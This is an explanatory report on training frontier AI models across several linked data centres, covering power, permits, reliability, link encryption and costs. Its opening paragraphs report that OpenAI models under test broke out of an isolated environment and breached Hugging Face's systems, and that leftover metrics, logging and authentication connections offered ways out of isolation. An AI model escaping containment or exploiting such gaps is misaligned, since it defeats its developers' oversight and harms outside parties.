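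OpenAI recently cut off its most advanced models from the internet during training because it was worried about what the models might do, rather than about theft. In July 2026, models that it was testing broke out of an isolated environment and breached Hugging Face's systems. According to UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* (2026), a misconfiguration gave internet access to a model in training on 20 September. OpenAI paused its most advanced training runs and restarted them on 1 October. Later that month it announced that it would train such models without internet access until better safeguards justify restoring it.

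The models still need web pages and software tools to practise on. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes an "offline world" of stored web material that the models can browse without connecting to live sites. OpenAI's tests found gaps in the isolation, and the company says it has fixed them and tightened its monitoring.

Some gaps were in services that have little to do with training. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that after the July incident OpenAI had kept a few outside connections for metrics, logging and authentication, and that almost every one of these services had a flaw that allowed limited internet access. A multi-site run needs the same services at every site. The developer can host them inside the boundary and share them between sites over the encrypted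 links, but any outside connection left at one site is a possible way out for the whole run.

Private fibre between a company's campuses is not part of the internet, so a training run can span several sites and still be offline. Cutting the models off from the internet is a weaker measure than a full air gap, in which the training network has no connection to any outside network. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in October that an air gap would in effect force research teams to work inside the data centres, in Iowa or elsewhere. According to UNN's account of his remarks, he called this a huge overhead and doubted whether the security gain would justify it for a company that did it alone. An OpenAI security engineer wrote on X that training runs need many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers constantly create and change the environments in which models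 train.

Neither of them put a figure on the cost, but the price of idle hardware allows a rough estimate. If an air gap made faults slower to diagnose and stretched Epoch AI's 100-day run by 5 per cent, the delay would cost about $400 million, as much as the delay Epoch AI allows for distance. Paying the researchers more to move would probably cost less. Paying even 1,000 people an extra $200,000 a year each would cost about $55 million over the run.

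Link encryption could let most researchers stay where they are. A developer that has already put 23 sites inside one security perimeter can add a protected office near its researchers and connect it with the same kind of encrypted link. The office needs far less bandwidth than a training site and doesn't have to store the weights, but it needs the same controls on who enters and what data leaves.

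## Power, permits and engineering effort as rival constraints

A developer choosing between one campus and several weighs more than signal delay and security. Developers usually split a run to get enough power, and permits, software and reliability are the usual reasons to keep it on one campus.

### Why one campus may not have enough power

According to Epoch AI, training clusters could reach 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, more than America's largest power plant, the Grand Coulee Dam, can produce. In 2024 John Ketchum, head of the utility company NextEra, said that some sites could readily support one gigawatt but that five gigawatts would take some work. Amin Vahdat, who runs Google's AI infrastructure, considers power a more basic limit than chips or manufacturing capacity, according to 张's Chinese account of an interview with him, *谷歌AI基建主管谈*.

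Meta's Prometheus campus already has buildings waiting for electricity. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* (2026) estimates from satellite images, drone video and regulatory filings that 471 megawatts of computing equipment was running there at the end of August 2026. Twelve more data halls, housed in weatherproof tents, looked complete but had no power. Epoch AI expected six of them to start in November, when an on-site gas plant was due, and the other six in July 2028, nearly two years after they appeared finished. The plant that the later six need will supply at most 250 megawatts.

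Companies build their own power plants partly to avoid waiting for a grid connection. Epoch AI reported in October 2025 that requests for 200 megawatts or more took over 55 months to process, about 17 times as long as a 100-day training run. But on-site generation is hard to expand to several gigawatts, because that would need a large gas pipeline. At the time, Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data centre with more than one gigawatt of off-grid power.

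Splitting a training run across sites does not by itself shorten the wait for grid connections. Each of the 23 sites in Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt design draws more than 300 megawatts, so a new connection for any of them would fall into the same slow category. A developer would need more than 50 sites to keep each one below 200 megawatts. The network could probably support that many, but every extra site needs its own permits and guards.

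Epoch AI's design instead relies on existing plants that rarely run. The Rock Springs plant in Maryland has almost 800 megawatts to spare. It generates 2 per cent of what it could in a year, because it runs only when local demand peaks. Epoch AI also cites 2025 research by Norris and colleagues, which found 76 gigawatts of spare capacity on the grid for data centres that can cut their consumption for 22 hours a year.

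Those hours slow training only slightly if the software can handle them. If all 22 fell within a 100-day run and each site reduced its work separately, the run would lose less than 1 per cent of its computing. But local peaks come at different times. If every site had to shut down completely for its 22 hours, no two shutdowns overlapped and each one stopped the whole run, the run would lose 506 hours, or 21 days. Spare grid capacity is therefore much more useful to a developer that can drop a site and continue training, as Meta's fault-tolerant method allows.

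Utilities also hesitate to sign very large contracts, because a utility that builds new lines for a multi-gigawatt customer could lose a lot of money if demand for AI falls or the customer goes bankrupt. Epoch AI suggests that this is one reason OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on larger partners to build data centres for them. Several smaller loads in different regions are less risky, because a utility can more easily replace a smaller customer.

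Transmission capacity is another limit. America's highest-capacity routes, with two circuits at 765 kilovolts, carry 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances, so a ten-gigawatt campus fed from far away would need at least two of them. China, India and the European Union have direct-current lines, some of which carry more than 10 gigawatts, so this limit is partly specific to America.

Large training jobs can also disrupt a grid, because their power consumption may change by hundreds of megawatts. Splitting a job across smaller sites reduces the change at any one point on the grid, although sites that train the same model speed up and slow down together.

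### What keeps a run on one campus

Developers nevertheless put great effort into keeping their chips together. Converge Digest reports that Meta moved all existing work out of five neighbouring data centres to gather enough power and cooling for 129,000 H100 chips. The company also dug new fibre trenches, quadrupled the network's capacity and designed robots to move the racks.

Vahdat said that putting ordinary processors and AI chips in separate buildings adds hundreds of microseconds of delay in network queues, raises costs and causes reliability problems. A signal covers 40 kilometres of fibre in 200 microseconds, so on a single campus queues can add far more delay than distance does.

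Keeping a large training run going is hard even at one site. When Meta first started Prometheus, it had about 1,000 interruptions a day for every 8,000 chips, according to *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов*, a report in the Russian trade publication ServerNews. Within a year Meta had cut this to about 11, partly by holding eight chips in every group of 72 in reserve. Lee and colleagues give a newer average of 54,000 chip-hours between interruptions, which would mean fewer than four a day for 8,000 chips, so the two figures probably count different events.

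In Epoch AI's design, a reserve of that size would take up a ninth of the chips, worth about $17 billion, or roughly four times the cost of the fibre network and its transceivers. A single campus with as many chips would need the same reserve, so the expense doesn't come from distance, but it gives a sense of how much developers already spend on reliability.

Distance adds failures of the long links and makes it more complicated to save copies of the model, schedule the work and synchronise the sites. Epoch AI lists these drawbacks but doesn't quantify them. Link failures would probably be few compared with machine failures, which would interrupt a run of that size about every 46 seconds. The engineering effort needed for the software is harder to judge, but most of it is needed only once because a company can reuse the software for later runs.

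More sites require more permits. The 23 gas plants in Epoch AI's design are in nine states, from Wisconsin to South Carolina, and the fibre cable linking them would also have to cross states in between, such as Indiana. Each state has its own rules, and each site needs local builders, technicians and materials. Epoch AI considers the fibre cheap but expects the permits for laying it across state lines to be complex.

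With that many applications, some delay is very likely. If each site had a one-in-ten chance of opening a year late, and the delays were independent, the chance of at least one late site would be 91 per cent. But an average site has only about 4 per cent of the total power, and the others could start without it. A single campus would have a one-in-ten chance of delay, but that delay would hold up the whole run.

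The cable route is more vulnerable, because the ring can work with one stretch missing but not two. A developer could fill a gap by renting capacity on existing fibre, if enough is available nearby.

Future training methods are a further risk. Any method that works across distant sites also works on one campus, but a method that needs constant communication may work only on one campus. Such a method could appear within the racks' life of about five years. The developer could then still use each site separately, but its largest run would shrink to about a thirteenth of the planned size, because the largest of the 23 sites has less than 800 megawatts. Epoch AI notes that current trends, such as the growth of reinforcement learning and synthetic data, favor methods that need less communication.

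### What companies have built

Several companies have linked data centres for training, but most have not published the distance between sites, the performance or the name of a model trained this way. The performance and capacity figures in the table come from the company or vendor that built each system.

| System | Distance | Published figures | Known frontier run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Fairwater sites, Wisconsin and Atlanta | about 1,100 km | 120,000 miles of dedicated fibre across the network | No model named |
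| Google's early Gemini models | not published | several sites, with data parallelism between groups of 4,096 chips | Yes |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.5 run | not published | several data centres | Yes |
| Google's Virgo network | not published | 134,000 chips in one data centre, more than a million across several | No model named |
| Meta's Prometheus | one business park | more than 85% goodput in pre-training | Yes, Muse Wonder |
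| WhiteFiber's two data centres | 83 km | 0.9 ms round trip, 136 terabits per second | No model named |
| China's research network | 2,000 km | 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre | No model named |

Microsoft has committed most clearly to training over long distances. The Atlanta site began operating in October 2025, and Microsoft says its linked sites will finish jobs in weeks instead of months. It has laid some of the fibre itself and repurposed lines it bought years ago. Mark Russinovich described training across regions as necessary, but said at the time that nobody had really run into the problem before because nobody had reached Microsoft's scale. Microsoft said the sites would support OpenAI and Microsoft's own research team, but did not name a model trained on both sites.

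The network's capacity may matter more than its length. Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, said in a speech in May 2025 that the network could carry up to 400 terabits per second. If two sites used all of that capacity, the gradients of Llama 4 Behemoth, which has 2 trillion weights, would take 80 milliseconds to send. The gradients of the 72-trillion-weight model in Epoch AI's design would take 2.9 seconds, more than half of its 4.8-second training step. Microsoft says the sites are meant for models with hundreds of trillions of weights. Training models of that size would require much more bandwidth or less frequent synchronisation.

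Google and OpenAI have both trained frontier models in more than one data centre. OpenAI has confirmed this for GPT-4.5 but has not published how far apart the data centres were. For Google's first Gemini, each group of 4,096 chips held a full copy of the model, and the groups exchanged gradients within and between data centres. Power may not have been the reason for splitting the training of later Gemini models. Epoch AI estimates that the run for Gemini 2.5 drew between 20 and 200 megawatts, which a single campus could supply, and suspects that Google used two to four neighbouring buildings.

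The Virgo network, which Google announced in April 2026, is much larger. Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks* describes it as connecting more than a million chips across multiple sites, and Techzine's *Google presents TPU 8t and TPU 8i chips; splits training and inference* (2026) gives a design target of over 97 per cent goodput. These are Google's figures for what the system can support, not results from a run. Tom's Hardware also reports that Google intends to treat a whole campus as a single system, so the sites may be close together.

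Prometheus trained Meta's Muse Wonder models, so it is the best-documented frontier system with many linked buildings. Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus*, a German trade report, says that some of these buildings are more than 100 kilometres apart, but Epoch AI's satellite survey places them all in one business park. The accounts may differ because the switches that join the buildings also connect Prometheus to Meta's other regions. If so, the long distances would describe the network and not the Muse Wonder run.

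*OCP Summit 2026* (Sunkad and Baldonado, 2026) describes regional backbone networks that Meta has built to cover longer distances than its multi-site clusters do. Meta encrypts the connections between its main aggregation switches with MACsec, so it already treats link encryption as a routine part of such a network.

WhiteFiber's link is a commercial product, and the evidence on its performance comes from DriveNets, the vendor that sold the network. Haim, in *Inside WhiteFiber’s long-distance scale-across deployment*, reports that the signal's travel time accounts for 0.83 of the 0.9 milliseconds of delay, so the equipment adds very little. DriveNets compared training steps run across both sites with steps run at one site, and found throughput "close to same-site levels" even with the most communication-heavy way of dividing the work. At 136 terabits per second, sending the gradients would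 take 40 milliseconds for a model as large as Nemotron-4 but 8.5 seconds for Epoch AI's model, so the result is weak evidence about the largest runs.

The Chinese figure is even harder to interpret. A round trip over 2,000 kilometres takes 20 milliseconds, or 0.4 per cent of a 5-second step. Efficiency of 98 per cent is therefore plausible for a run that synchronises once per step, but equally plausible for work that hardly needs the link. NVIDIA's 96 per cent over 1,000 kilometres is more informative because the company named the model and the number of chips.

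### Larger campuses and the choice to split

Developers are still expanding single campuses. In October 2025 Epoch AI listed plans to enlarge xAI's Colossus in Memphis from 350 megawatts to 1.5 gigawatts and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, from 240 megawatts to 1.2 gigawatts. The data-centre company Crusoe was building a 1.8-gigawatt site in Wyoming that it said could grow to 10 gigawatts. Epoch AI expects the computing equipment at Prometheus to reach about one gigawatt in 2028, at a total cost of $38.7 billion.

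Epoch AI forecasts that companies will secure the largest sites they can and split a run only when they have no alternative. It expects single sites of up to about a gigawatt and groups of linked sites for runs of more than 10 gigawatts, which leaves open what companies will do between these sizes. Microsoft's reasons for building in Atlanta fit the forecast, but the company linked its sites well before any run needed 10 gigawatts. If Crusoe succeeds in Wyoming, one campus could host a run that Epoch AI expects companies to split.

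Because splitting is feasible, Epoch AI also concludes that power is unlikely to slow the growth of AI training significantly. Prometheus is a reason for caution, because six finished halls there may wait until 2028 for a plant of at most 250 megawatts, less power than any of the 23 sites in the ten-gigawatt design would need. Linking sites helps only if each one can get its few hundred megawatts sooner than a large campus could get its gigawatts.

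### Anthropic's six-week delay

Security can also delay a run for reasons unrelated to the distance between sites. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from that month to January. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that chief executive Dario Amodei wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference to alignment projects.

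Six weeks is more than eight times the five days that Epoch AI allows for distance. Leaving the racks in Epoch AI's design idle for six weeks would waste about $3.4 billion. Anthropic's actual cost is probably far smaller, because a company can use its chips for other work while it waits.

The published reasons for the delay do not include the number of sites. Thieves can target weights at a single campus too, and alignment does not depend on where the chips are. The delay is also imperfect evidence of how long security work takes, because some of the six weeks may reflect a choice about pace. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that developers should deliberately slow down at this stage, and presents Anthropic's voluntary steps as a demonstration of the principles he wants in law.

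### The constraints side by side

The table uses Epoch AI's 100-day, ten-gigawatt run for any row without another example. The money figures can't be added together because some are for chip time and others are for construction.

| Constraint | Time | Money | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection of 200 MW or more | over 55 months | no estimate | Moderate: one figure from 2025, which also applies to each large site in a split run |
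| New on-site power plant | nearly 2 years for finished halls at Prometheus | no estimate | Good for the wait so far; the end date is a forecast |
| Data exchange between 23 sites | up to 5 days | about $400 million of chip time | Moderate: a calculation that depends on the batch size, supported by NVIDIA's smaller run |
| Fibre network | no estimate | about $4 billion | Moderate: list prices and an assumed price for transceivers |
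| Permits in nine or more states | unknown | unknown | Weak: a reasoned argument without data |
| Multi-site software and extra failures | unknown | unknown | Weak for the added cost; good evidence that reliability is already expensive on one campus |
| Future methods that need more communication | unknown | largest run shrinks to about a thirteenth | Speculative |
| Protecting 22 more sites | no estimate | $2 billion to $22 billion | Weak: assumed staffing and building costs |
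| Encrypting the links | less than 0.1% of each step | about $2 billion for a second layer | Good for the time; the price is an assumption |
| Security and alignment work before a run | at least 6 weeks at Anthropic | up to $3.4 billion if all racks stood idle | Good for the delay; no evidence that the number of sites caused it |
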